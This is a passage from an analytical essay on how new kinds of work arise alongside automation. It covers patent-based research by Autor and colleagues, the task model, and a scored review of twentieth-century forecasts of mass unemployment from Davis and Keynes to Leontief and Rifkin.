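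The estimate covers every new title, whatever its cause, including drama therapist, sommelier and cybersecurity analyst, so it does not mean that automation created these jobs. *New Frontiers* found that inventions that automated an occupation's tasks did not predict where new titles would appear.

A high share of new work doesn't show that employment held up. In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers, all doing old work, machines could eliminate 900 jobs while 150 people found new work. Then 60% of the 250 people still employed would be doing new work, although employment had fallen by three quarters. American employment did grow greatly after 1940, but the evidence for that is the total number of people in work.

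The 60% share also built up over 78 years, longer than a working life, so it is a very poor guide to how soon someone who loses a job will find another. Many of the telephone operators who lost their jobs in the 1920s and 1930s had retired by the time most of these titles entered the index.

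## Where new work comes from, and how much of it could be foreseen

The direct counts show how many people do new work, but a forecaster also needs to know what makes it appear. Economists' leading explanation is the task model, and Autor and colleagues have tested parts of it against the dates in the census index. They examined which occupations and places had gained new work in past decades, and why. Nobody has tested their findings as forecasts, but the findings help show what a forecaster at the time could have known.

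### The task model

In the task model, output comes from a range of tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, study two kinds of change. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which is displacement. New tasks that need people bring labour back in, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

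The simplest version fits in one line. Arrange the tasks in order, from those best suited to machines to those best suited to people, and number them so that the list runs from N − 1 to N and always has a length of 1. Machines do everything below a point I, and people do the rest. If firms spend the same amount on every task, then:

labour's share of income = N − I

Automation raises I, the point on the list of tasks below which machines do the work, so labour's share of income falls. A new task raises N, the top of the list. People do the new task, and an obsolete task that machines were doing drops off the bottom, so labour's share rises.

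In the earlier invented example, labour's share fell from 60% to 54%, which in this model means firms automated 6% of all tasks. If they then added 6% new tasks, labour's share would return to 60%.

| Invented example | N | I | Labour's share | Output | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.40 | 60% | 100 | 60.0 |
| After automation | 1.00 | 0.46 | 54% | 110 | 59.4 |
| After new tasks as well | 1.06 | 0.46 | 60% | 110 | 66.0 |

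The last row keeps output at 110 to show the effect on labour's share alone, though new tasks would normally raise output too. In the model, automation can raise or lower total pay, but new tasks always increase the demand for labour because they raise both output and labour's share. This assumes that people do the new tasks, though machines might do those as well.

Without new tasks, labour's share of income could only fall, because firms rarely give automated work back to people. Autor and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that the share has both risen and fallen over the decades, so something must also push it up.

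New tasks are hard to observe directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from industry data. Roughly, they attributed to new tasks any rise in labour's share of an industry's income that wages and prices could not explain. They concluded that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly. With this method, however, anything else that raised labour's share, such as stronger trade unions, could be mistaken for new tasks.

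### Matching patents to occupations

In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues measured inventions separately from new job titles. They compared two descriptions of each occupation with the text of every US utility patent (the ordinary kind, for things that work in a new way) issued between 1920 and 2018.

One description covered what workers do and came from the duties in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (the 1939 edition for 1940–1980 and the 1977 edition for 1980–2018). The researchers counted a patent that resembled these duties as an automation innovation, because a machine that does a worker's duties can replace the worker. The other description covered what the occupation produces and consisted of its job titles in the census index. A patent that resembled these titles counted as an augmentation innovation, because it probably improved or extended the occupation's output.

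To compare the texts, the researchers kept only the nouns and verbs and turned each word into a list of numbers called a word embedding. Words with related meanings have similar embeddings, which helps match patents to job descriptions, since the two often use different words for similar things. They averaged the embeddings for each text, giving more weight to distinctive words, and measured how close each patent was to each occupation. In each decade they kept the closest 15% of pairs. They then added up the patents matched to each occupation, giving more weight to those that later inventors cited often.

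The method classed a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing apparatus as automation for mail and paper handlers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails as augmentation for the occupation that includes fingernail technicians. A patent can count as both. One patent, "Methods and apparatus for storing confidential information," counted as augmentation for computer scientists and automation for billing clerks.

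Job titles are an imperfect guide to what an occupation produces. "Automatic welding machine operator," for instance, includes the name of a tool, so a patent for a better welding machine could match it even if the machine needed fewer operators. Patents also omit inventions that firms keep secret. The main test of the method is therefore whether the two measures behave differently, as the model predicts.

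The two measures are hard to separate because the same occupations tend to attract both kinds of patent. Across occupations, the correlation between the measures was 0.63 in 1940–1980 and 0.74 in 1980–2018. But elevator operators, typesetters and telegraph operators had much more automation than augmentation before 1980, and so did machinists and cabinetmakers after 1980. Industrial engineers had much more augmentation than automation after 1980.

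### Which patents went with new titles

Autor and colleagues then asked whether occupations with more patents of each kind gained more new titles in the same decade. They compared occupations within a decade and adjusted for how many people worked in each, since a large occupation may gain more titles simply because more people write about it on their forms.

Among occupations in the same broad group, such as professionals or production workers, those with 10% more augmentation patents gained about 2.1% more new titles over the decade. Those with 10% more automation patents gained 0.2% more, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Automation patents seemed to go with new titles when the researchers looked at them alone, but the link disappeared once they accounted for augmentation patents.

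An effect of 2.1% is modest. At that rate, an occupation would need about thirty times as many augmentation patents as another to gain twice as many new titles. A gap that large is roughly one standard deviation in the data, so such differences exist. The relationship held in 11 of the 12 broad groups, all except transport.

Autor and colleagues used the census index both to count new titles and to match patents to occupations, so the link between the two could be circular. If "Wind turbine technician" entered the index, for example, the new title could itself attract wind patents to the occupation, and titles and patents would rise together even if the patents had created no work. The researchers repeated the analysis after removing each decade's new titles before matching, and again using only the index from the start of each four-decade period. Both versions gave similar results, so circularity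 doesn't explain the link.

The lack of a link for automation is less informative than it looks, because the Bureau rarely removes extinct titles and so the index cannot show automation destroying a specialism. Automation patents are probably not just a poor measure of augmentation, since in the study they went with falling employment, while augmentation patents went with rising employment.

### Breakthroughs from two decades earlier

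A third factor could cause both patents and new job titles to increase. If people became richer and wanted more dental care, inventors would patent more dental equipment and dentists would specialise, even if the new equipment was not the reason they specialised. Autor and colleagues note that such demand should also increase automation patents, which were not associated with new titles, but they still wanted a stronger test.

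Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the cause a researcher wants to measure. They took their definition of a breakthrough from a 2021 study by Bryan Kelly and colleagues, which compared the text of patents. A breakthrough's text differs from that of patents from the previous five years but resembles that of patents from the next ten, which suggests that later inventors built on it. Autor and colleagues used the top 10% in each decade.

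Breakthrough patents moved into new fields about twenty years before patents in general did. From 1900 to 1920 they were mostly in engineering, transport and manufacturing processes. They shifted towards chemistry between 1920 and 1960, then to instruments, information technology and electronics. A technology class with 10% more breakthroughs had about 4% more patents two decades later, even after allowing for the ordinary patents it already had. Classes with many ordinary patents did not go on to have more breakthroughs.

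The researchers therefore split occupations by whether their exposure to breakthroughs from twenty years earlier was above or below the median. They controlled for exposure to all patents from that time, so that the comparison would not just pick out occupations that always attract inventors. They then measured the effect of only the later patents that the earlier breakthroughs accounted for.

| Effect of 10% more patents, per decade | Plain comparison | Using earlier breakthroughs |
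|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: new titles | +2.1% | +2.0% |
| Automation: new titles | +0.2% (not distinguishable from zero) | +0.4% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Augmentation: employment growth | +0.14 points | +0.36 points |
| Automation: employment growth | −0.10 points | −0.42 points |

The employment rows compare occupations within the same industry, so they leave out any effect an invention has on the size of the whole industry.

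The estimates for new titles barely changed, which is fairly good evidence that augmentation causes new work. The employment effects grew, probably because matching patents by text is imprecise and the errors make the effect look smaller in a plain comparison.

The test depends on the assumption that old breakthroughs affect new titles only through later patents. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, a breakthrough in electronics led universities to open electronics departments, whose graduates created new specialisms without patenting anything. The results for 1940–1980 are also weaker, because breakthroughs predicted later patents less reliably in those decades, and Autor and colleagues advise caution about these results.

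### Changes in demand

New job titles also depend on what people buy. Imports from China grew quickly from the early 1990s and reduced demand for many goods made in America. To measure this, Autor and colleagues used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries, which reflects China's rising productivity more than conditions in the United States. They calculated each occupation's exposure from the industries that employed its workers.

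Occupations more exposed to imports gained fewer new titles between 1990 and 2018. The estimated effect is more than three times its standard error, and it remained after the researchers controlled for augmentation patents and changes in the occupation's employment. They found no sign that the same occupations were already gaining fewer titles from 1970 to 1990, before the imports arrived. Import competition therefore seems to have reduced the variety of work as well as the number of jobs.

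The researchers used changes in the population's age structure to measure rising demand. People of different ages buy different things, so these changes shift spending between industries in a predictable way. Occupations with 10% more exposure to this demand gained about 1.5% more new titles between 1980 and 2018.

Demographic demand and augmentation patents were almost uncorrelated and affected different occupations. Patents accounted for most of the predicted new titles among electrical engineers and computer systems analysts. Demography helped explain new titles among housekeepers, waiters, food preparation workers and practical nurses, where there are few relevant patents. Demographic demand partly explains why nearly half of new titles have no obvious technological origin, though it can't account for tastes that have little to do with age, such as a new interest in tattoos.

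### Wartime plants

In a 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues studied a case where the government created the demand. During the Second World War it paid for large factories to make military equipment, often in places with little industry. Andrew Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum had already compared counties that received plants worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not, leaving out major manufacturing centres and the neighbours of counties with plants. Autor and colleagues applied the same comparison to new work, using the job descriptions people wrote on their 1940 and 1950 census forms.

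In 1940 the two groups of counties had almost the same share of workers in new work. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and 0.61 points higher among their manufacturing workers. Most of the difference was in job titles linked to technology. The similar shares in 1940 suggest that the plants caused the later difference, but one earlier census is not enough to rule out that the counties were already changing in different ways.

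People who already lived there did much of this new work. Workers who lived in one of these counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely than similar workers elsewhere to be doing new work in 1950, whether or not they had moved.

An increase of 0.35 points is small compared with the 7.2% of all American workers who were doing new work in 1950. Total employment also grew about ten points faster in the counties with plants, so most of the additional jobs must have been in existing kinds of work. Still, this is the clearest case in which a forecaster could have acted on public information. Anyone with a list of the plants in 1943 had good reason to expect more new work in those counties, but could not have predicted the job titles from it.

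### What new work pays

If new work needs skills that few people have, it should pay more. Between 2011 and 2023, workers whose job titles were introduced since 1970 earned about 16% more than other workers, but mainly because those titles are concentrated in well-paid occupations. When Autor and colleagues compared workers with similar backgrounds in the same detailed occupation, industry and county, the premium fell to 1.8%. The equivalent premium in 1950 was 1.4%. In both periods, the premium was several times larger for new titles linked to technology than for other new titles.

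The premium was largest for the newest titles:

| When the title entered the index | All new work | Linked to technology | Other new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | about 0 | −1.3% |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2018 | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.0% |

Autor and colleagues interpret this as a premium that fades as more people learn the skill or as demand for it falls. All these figures come from the same recent surveys, so they do not show what the 1970s titles paid when they were new. Those titles may never have paid much, but the same pattern appears for new work with and without a link to technology, and it would be a coincidence if newer titles happened to be better jobs in both groups.

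Another possibility is that new work attracts people who would earn more anyway. The researchers linked 1.8 million workers between the 1940 and 1950 censuses. People who had done new work in 1940 earned about 1% more in 1950 than similar people who had not, after allowing for whether they were still doing new work. Allowing for their 1940 pay as well reduced the difference to 0.7%, which is only weakly significant. About 19% of those in new work in 1940 were in new work again ten years later, compared with 7% of everyone else, and some of the first group had moved to titles that were not in the index in 1940.

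Even a correct forecast of many new jobs in a field may mislead someone deciding what to study, because the extra pay for new work may have shrunk by the time they qualify. New work also goes more often to younger workers than to older ones in the same occupation, so it is a poor substitute for a job that a 55-year-old has lost.

### Automation since 1980

Autor and colleagues' 2024 results for the two halves of their period differ in a way that matters for anyone extrapolating from the past. This table shows how 10% more patents of each kind affected employment growth, in percentage points per decade:

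| | Augmentation, 1940–1980 | Augmentation, 1980–2018 | Automation, 1940–1980 | Automation, 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | +0.21 | +0.08 | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Using earlier breakthroughs | +0.52 | +0.28 | −0.28 | −0.51 |

Automation's harm to employment in an occupation seems to have grown, while augmentation's benefit has not grown and may have shrunk. The link between augmentation patents and new job titles also weakened. Before 1980, 10% more patents went with about 2.6% more new titles per decade, compared with 1.4% afterwards.

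The Bureau's uneven updating of the index probably doesn't explain this, because uneven updating wouldn't obviously weaken the link between titles and patents. Employment figures don't depend on the index, and they changed in the same direction. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, which came from industry data, did too.

Even so, Autor and colleagues say their measures are too new to support definitive conclusions about acceleration or deceleration. The scale of the patent measures is somewhat arbitrary, and 10% more matched patents may not mean the same amount of invention in 1950 as in 2000. The two periods also rely on different editions of the *Dictionary* and different sets of occupations. In the row that uses earlier breakthroughs, the early estimates are so imprecise that, by a rough calculation, neither change is larger than its standard error. In the plain comparison, each change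 is more than two standard errors, but that comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

The estimates show that occupations with more automation patents have fallen further behind other occupations in the same industry, but not that automation has destroyed more jobs overall since 1980.

### What a forecaster could have used

Someone forecasting in 1980 could not have used the plain comparison, because it relates new titles to patents from the same decade. The earlier breakthroughs are more promising. Kelly and colleagues' method needs ten years of later patents to identify a breakthrough, so a forecaster around 1980 could in principle have identified the breakthroughs of the 1960s and used them to forecast the new titles of the 1980s. The patents were public, but nobody in 1980 had the software to compare the texts of millions of them.

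Population aging was easier to foresee. Nearly everyone who would be over 60 in 2000 was already an adult in 1980, so a forecaster could have expected more demand for nursing and personal care. Growth in Chinese imports was much harder to foresee because it depended on political decisions in China and on trade agreements that governments had not yet made.

The pattern of new work in the 1970s would have been a poor guide to the occupations and cities where it appeared after 1980. Berger and Frey (2016), in *Did the Computer Revolution shift the fortunes of U.S. cities?*, used Lin's title lists and found that new titles in the 1970s tended to appear in occupations that relied on routine skills, and after 1980 mainly in occupations that relied on abstract ones. *Technology Shocks and Urban Evolutions*, an earlier version of the study, shows how this changed the geography of new work. Pottsville,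 Pennsylvania, with its history of coal mining and textiles, was one of the fastest American cities to move workers into new occupations before 1980 and one of the slowest afterwards. Champaign, Illinois, went from slow to fast.

Even forecasters who knew that computers would be important could have misjudged which jobs they would create. In the 1970s computers created routine work for airline reservation clerks and data entry workers. In the 1980s personal computers took over much of this kind of work, while new jobs appeared in programming and systems analysis. A careful observer of offices in 1975 could therefore have wrongly expected computers to keep adding routine jobs.

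Some new jobs were easier to foresee than others, as Berger and Frey's ranking of occupations by their share of new titles shows. For the 1990s, eight of the top ten were directly related to computers, including network administrators and database administrators, and a well-informed forecaster in 1990 might have guessed several of them. The top ten for the 1980s included computer systems analysts but also parking lot attendants, two thirds of whose titles were new. Berger and Frey suggest a link to digital parking meters, which arrived in the mid-1980s. Even if they are right, few people who knew about the meters would have predicted a new title like "Parking lot signaler".

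By the patent measure, radiologic technicians had a lot of automation relative to augmentation after 1980. In the model, that balance is linked to falling employment, so a forecaster who relied on it might have expected the occupation to decline. Yet 70% of the occupation's titles in the 1991 *Dictionary* were new since 1977, partly because of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which scans the body with magnetic fields and radio waves. An inventor patented an MRI machine in 1974 and doctors made the first clinically useful body scan in 1980, so a specialist could have foreseen the title "Special procedures technologist, MRI" several years ahead.

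About 83% of the occupations that Autor and colleagues studied gained at least one new title in any given decade, so forecasting only that an occupation will gain some would also be too easy. A useful forecast has to identify which occupations will gain many.

Patents can help predict which occupations will gain new job titles, but the size of their effect changed over time. Suppose a forecaster in 1980 had known the results for 1940–1980 and applied them to two occupations in the same broad group, one with ten times as many augmentation patents as the other. The forecaster would have expected the one with more patents to gain about 80% more new titles per decade, but the results for 1980–2018 imply about 40% more. The forecaster would have ranked the two occupations correctly, on average, but overstated the gap by a factor of two.

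Forecasting the total amount of new work is harder still. Autor and colleagues compare occupations within each decade, so their results would look the same if every occupation had gained twice as many new titles. They explain how new titles were distributed across occupations, but not how many there would be. A forecast of total employment would also have to predict how many people would do the new work.

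A proper test would use only information available in a given year to predict each occupation's new titles over the next two decades, then compare the prediction with that of a naive model, such as one in which each occupation keeps its previous share of new titles. The data for such a test exist, at least for the later decades, but none of these studies included one. A forecaster could probably have identified some of the broad occupations where new work would appear, but without such a test, it is unclear how much better the forecast would have been than a naive model's.

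In the meantime, there may be more to gain from noticing new work sooner. In 2026 Autor and colleagues suggested looking for new specialties in people's write-ins instead of waiting for the Bureau to update the index. The American Community Survey collects write-ins every year, so researchers could spot a growing job long before the index's next edition, though only once people are already doing it.

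## Forecasts of mass unemployment, from the 1920s to the 1990s

A forecaster who studied the right patents might have guessed which occupations would gain new titles, but not how much new work there would be in total. The best-known forecasters of the twentieth century mostly made claims about the total, not about individual occupations. They argued that machines were putting people out of work faster than those people could find other jobs, or that one day there would be no other jobs for them to find.

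The table gives annual averages for the United States from the Current Population Survey, which can be used to check these claims. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| Year | People in work | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 69.3 million | 5.2% | 58.7% |
| 1969 | 77.9 million | 3.5% | 60.1% |
| 1975 | 85.8 million | 8.5% | 61.2% |
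| 1983 | 100.8 million | 9.6% | 64.0% |
| 1995 | 124.9 million | 5.6% | 66.6% |
| 2000 | 136.9 million | 4.0% | 67.1% |

Employment nearly doubled between 1964 and 2000, so forecasts that it would shrink over that period were wrong. But few of the forecasters gave a date, and some did not expect a lasting fall.

### Davis and Keynes on the speed of change

In 1927 James J. Davis, the US Secretary of Labor, granted that new industries had always absorbed the workers displaced by machines, but he thought machines had lately been arriving faster than new industries. He asked whether this would leave the country with "a state of chronic and increasing unemployment". Atkinson (2016), in *Technology may disrupt occupations, but it won’t kill jobs*, quotes the passage, which the economist Lloyd Ulman had included in the fiftieth-anniversary issue of the *Monthly Labor Review* in 1965.

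Davis feared that new work was growing more slowly than old work was disappearing, though he did not expect new work to run out. He posed this worry as a question, gave no date or number, and left open whether the gap would close.

The mass unemployment Davis feared soon arrived. By 1933 about a quarter of the American labour force was out of work, and unemployment stayed high until the Second World War. Most economists blame a collapse in spending for this, not machinery, so his worry is a poor example of a forecast that came true. The jobs came back when the government began buying weapons, although factories had kept their machines. Evidence from telephone exchanges also supports this explanation, since the switch to dial reduced young women's employment mainly in cities where the Depression hit early and hard.

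John Maynard Keynes made a similar point about speed in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which began as a talk he wrote for a boys' school in 1928, according to The Japan Times (2024). He described technological unemployment as a new disease, in which ways of saving labour were "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He also called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", so he was not forecasting permanent mass unemployment.

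Keynes expected living standards in the leading countries to be four to eight times as high by about 2030 as they were in 1930, and he thought people might share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week.

Keynes's forecast about living standards required only ordinary growth. They quadruple in a century if they grow by 1.4% a year, and rise eightfold at 2.1%. Income per person in Britain and the United States is already more than four times its 1930 level. Keynes also thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter as much human effort within his contemporaries' lifetimes. American farms achieved this after the war, when their output per hour grew by 5.7% a year. At that rate, the labour needed for a given harvest falls to a quarter in 25 years.

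Keynes's forecast of working hours was less accurate. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which come from wanting to be ahead of their neighbours. He thought relative needs might have no limit, but he expected rich countries to satisfy the absolute ones and then prefer leisure. He assumed people would still want a little work to keep them contented, so he suggested a three-hour day.

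American workers averaged about 2,440 hours a year in 1930 and 2,000 in 1964, according to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), a report by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. If hours had kept falling at that rate, they would reach about 1,360 a year by 2030, or 26 a week, which is still well above the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and most of the productivity gains since then have gone to the well-off. Americans still work about 1,800 hours a year.

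Keynes had assumed no important wars and no important growth in population, and both assumptions proved wrong. That partly excuses his forecast, but I suspect the wars contributed less to the error than people's desire to buy more things.

Many new titles in the census index, such as sommelier and conference planner, support this because they serve wants that Keynes would hardly have called absolute. He did not discuss what new occupations might appear.

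### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American activists, academics and writers, sent President Johnson a memorandum about three revolutions: in weapons, in human rights and in cybernation, their term for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who added that he did not entirely agree.

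*The Triple Revolution* (1964) argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% for the previous few years, and the memorandum estimated that 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, because many had given up looking. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, and it expected this growth to speed up. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, it credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000.

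The committee predicted "no significant job creation" in the private sector in coming years if computers spread through services as many experts expected. It foresaw more work in teaching and public works, which it wanted the government to fund, but warned that this was unlikely to produce full employment. It therefore proposed giving everyone an adequate income as a right.

Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, went further in a footnote, arguing that machines would take the new conventional jobs as well. Their view contradicts the task model's assumption that people do the new tasks. Schneider and Vipond find the same argument in current debates about artificial intelligence.

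The committee declined to give an exact pace and dated its forecast only to the "coming years." Over the next five years private employers added more than 9 million jobs, and unemployment fell to 3.4%. Growth in output per hour slowed sharply after 1973, whereas the committee had expected it to speed up.

The committee's error is partly excusable, because it had warned that military and space spending was holding unemployment down, and The American Interest, a magazine, credits the Vietnam War with the fall to 3.4%. But unemployment had already dropped from 5.4% to about 4% by early 1966, which the National Commission attributed to tax cuts and other measures that began in 1964. The war added to a recovery that the committee had thought impossible.

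The committee was closer to the truth about people who stop looking for work. Labor force participation rose overall because far more women took jobs, but among men aged 25 to 54 it fell from about 97% in 1964 to about 92% in 2000. Economists disagree about how much of that decline machines caused.

### Why the 1966 Commission expected demand to absorb displaced workers

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964 because it feared that machines were causing high unemployment. Howard R. Bowen chaired the commission, whose members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the car workers' union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

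The members disagreed with the view that a glut of productivity would soon make paid work obsolete. They wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". In their view, machines had a lot to do with who lost a job, but total spending on goods and services mostly determined how many people were out of work and for how long.

Their reasoning rests on a sum. Unemployment stays level when:

growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − yearly fall in hours worked

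The Commission expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8% a year over the following decade and the labour force by 1.9%, while working hours fell by 0.3 or 0.4%. Output would therefore have to grow by a little over 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. With faster growth, employers would absorb workers displaced by machines as well as new entrants to the labour force.

The Commission could point to the recent link between growth and unemployment. Output grew by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment rose. Output then grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. In 1965 the unemployment rate for people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, while the rate for college graduates barely moved. The recovery should not have helped less-educated workers if machines had made them unemployable.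 The Commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers start with the workers they like best and reach the back only when they need more people.

The Commission also acknowledged that the argument depended on an unusually good decade for the American economy, which had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5% a year for long. The members trusted governments to manage spending well enough to achieve that growth.

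They did not try to name the jobs people would move into. They thought a ten-year forecast was feasible because their research suggested that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach its first commercial use, and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. Any invention that would have a large effect by 1975 was therefore probably already visible.

The Commission conceded that some groups had fared badly. The number of farmers and farm workers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in seven years. Many who left the land, especially Black workers, had poor schooling, faced discrimination and moved from rural poverty to urban ghettos. The Commission warned that if nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate.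 If they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would still be about two and a half times the national rate. The Commission recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work and a minimum income for every family, which was fairly close to what the Triple Revolution committee wanted.

The Commission used official occupational projections for 1975 that assumed 3% unemployment and put total employment at 88.7 million. Actual employment was 85.8 million, though part of the gap arises because the later count leaves out 14- and 15-year-olds. As the Commission expected, the economy had absorbed millions of displaced workers and new arrivals, but a severe recession had pushed unemployment to 8.5%. Nonwhite unemployment was about 14%, only 1.6 times the national rate, a lower ratio than in either of the Commission's warnings. But because unemployment was so high overall,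 the nonwhite rate was only slightly below the 15% or more (five times the assumed 3%) that the worse warning implied.

The Commission had written that any future rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy, not technology. No unemployment figure could refute this claim if it is taken literally. Productivity is a fairer test, and it supports the Commission's claim. If machines had caused the high unemployment of the mid-1970s, output per hour should have been growing unusually fast, but it was growing slowly.

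### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, gave the most careful argument for long-run pessimism in his chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints the chapter.

Leontief argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle and so made workers' minds more valuable, which raised wages, but that computers would replace mental work too. In principle, a machine could replace anyone whose job consisted of following specific instructions, so labour's role in production was "bound to diminish", as that of horses had when tractors arrived. Lower wages would only delay this, just as feeding horses fewer oats could only have delayed their replacement by tractors.

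He had been using the comparison since 1966, according to the online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. The number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85% between 1910 and 1960.

Leontief knew that workers who lost factory jobs were moving into services. He thought this shift would slow once services made up 60, 70 or even 90% of output, and that computers were replacing people in services even faster than in old industries. He expected job losses to exceed new jobs after that, but gave no date. He wanted shorter hours, longer schooling and earlier retirement to share out the work, with government payments to make up for lost wages.

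One of his examples shows that the argument leaves out growth in demand. To explain why productivity figures can mislead, he imagined a telephone exchange where automatic switchboards gradually replace all 1,500 operators while the number of calls stays the same. In real exchanges, the number of calls grew enormously, and the United States had more operators in 1940 than in 1920. Most of those jobs eventually disappeared, but by then women were doing many kinds of work that did not exist in 1920.

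Leontief's comparison of workers to horses has a similar gap. Horses were useful mainly for their strength and could not learn another trade. Leontief was right that no economic law guarantees a displaced worker another job, but to show that workers would be replaced as horses were, he also needed to show that no new work would require abilities that machines lacked. He allowed one exception, creative imagination, but thought few people had enough of it to earn a living.

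Time reported unemployment of 10.2% nationally and 14.9% in Michigan during the slump of the early 1980s. In 1982 Leontief described a "chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next. Conversable Economist (2016), an economics blog, found that unemployment had since fallen to 5.5% or lower in several periods. The number of Americans in work rose by 36 million between 1983 and 2000.

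Leontief was right about two other things. He expected labour's share of national income to fall, which was unusual for an economist at the time, and it has fallen since the early 2000s. He also expected work done by following instructions to be vulnerable, and after 1980 new work became much rarer in middle-paid production and office jobs. He was wrong to expect automation to bring industries back from low-wage countries, as the later surge in Chinese imports showed.

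### A model with a fixed list of jobs

Three years later, *The future impact of automation on workers*, by Leontief and the economist Faye Duchin, estimated the effects of computers up to 2000. It concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by then, provided the economy made a smooth transition.

They used an input-output model, which tracks how much each industry buys from every other. If households want more cars, for example, the model gives the extra steel, rubber and electricity needed to make them. It then converts each industry's output into workers:

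workers needed in an occupation = total, over all industries, of (output × workers per unit of output)

To represent computers, a modeller lowers the number of workers per unit of output in the jobs that computers speed up, and adds the workers who make the computers. This captures effects that a study of one factory would miss. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987) thought the approach powerful but listed several drawbacks in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*. The model used 53 occupations and ignored the extra demand that would follow if computers made products cheaper.

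The model used a fixed list of occupations. It could add workers to an existing category, such as computer programmers, but it could not show people moving into an occupation that was not on the list.

Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, objected to what Leontief and Duchin's model implied for office work. Leontief and Duchin had assumed that word processors would raise the productivity of typists and secretaries by 500%, based on a short, unsigned trade article five times as optimistic as the others they cited. They had also ruled out the possibility that cheaper typing would increase demand for it.

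If an office's 600 typists each become six times as productive, it needs only 100 of them to do the same work. If managers then ask for three times as many drafts, it needs 300. Half the jobs still disappear, but a model that holds the number of drafts constant would predict the loss of five in six.

Hunt and Hunt found no persuasive evidence that clerical employment would decline, and expected it to grow at an average or slightly below-average rate. It grew by only about 14% between 1983 and 2000, while total employment rose by more than a third. Hunt and Hunt were right to expect growth, but the prospects for office work were worse than they appeared, as Leontief and Duchin had argued.

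Unemployment was 4.0% in 2000, so Leontief and Duchin's forecast of total employment also held up. People remember Leontief for comparing workers to horses, but the only forecast he gave a date for was reassuring and correct.

### Rifkin and the end of work

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on technology and society, predicted in *The End of Work* (1995) that automation would create new work, but far too little of it. He argued that factories had hired the workers whom machines replaced on farms, and that services had hired workers when factories automated. Now computers were spreading through factories and services at once. He expected only knowledge work to grow, and thought it would employ a small elite, such as scientists, programmers and consultants. He proposed a shorter working week and public support for people doing voluntary work in their communities.

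Rifkin mostly wrote about the coming decades without giving a year, but he repeated an estimate that factories would employ fewer than 2% of the world's workers by 2020. The actual share was more than 10%. In the United States, employment grew by 12 million in the five years after the book appeared.

New work also went to many people outside a knowledge elite. In the direct count for 2011–2023, professionals made up less than a quarter of the people in new work, and many of the others were in health services, clerical work or technical jobs. Rifkin's worry about workers without a college education is better supported, since much of the new work open to them paid poorly.

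### Scoring the forecasts

The table compares the forecasts on the four questions that a forecast about automation can answer.

| Forecast | Jobs that would shrink | Total employment | Mix of occupations | New kinds of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, 1927 | None named | Raised a worry, with no date | Nothing | Too slow |
| Keynes, 1930 | Farming, mining, factories: broadly right | Fifteen-hour week by 2030: far off | Nothing | Would catch up, but none named |
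| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964 | Routine work: partly right | No private job growth: wrong | More teaching: right | Little outside the public sector: wrong |
| National Commission, 1966 | Farming: right | Growth: right; 3% unemployment: wrong | More services and professionals: right | Expected, but not described |
| Leontief, 1983 | Routine work: right | Long-run decline, with no date | Services would stop absorbing people: wrong so far | Not considered |
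| Leontief and Duchin, 1986 | Office work: right direction | No dramatic unemployment by 2000: right | Slower office growth: right | Mostly excluded by the model |
| Rifkin, 1995 | Factory and office work: overstated | Decline: wrong so far | Small knowledge elite: mostly wrong | Too little: wrong so far |

The pessimists were most accurate about which jobs would shrink, as the telephone engineers had been, and least accurate about total employment, which the Commission forecast better. None of the optimists or pessimists in the table named the new work that would offset the losses.

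### Were the pessimists always wrong?

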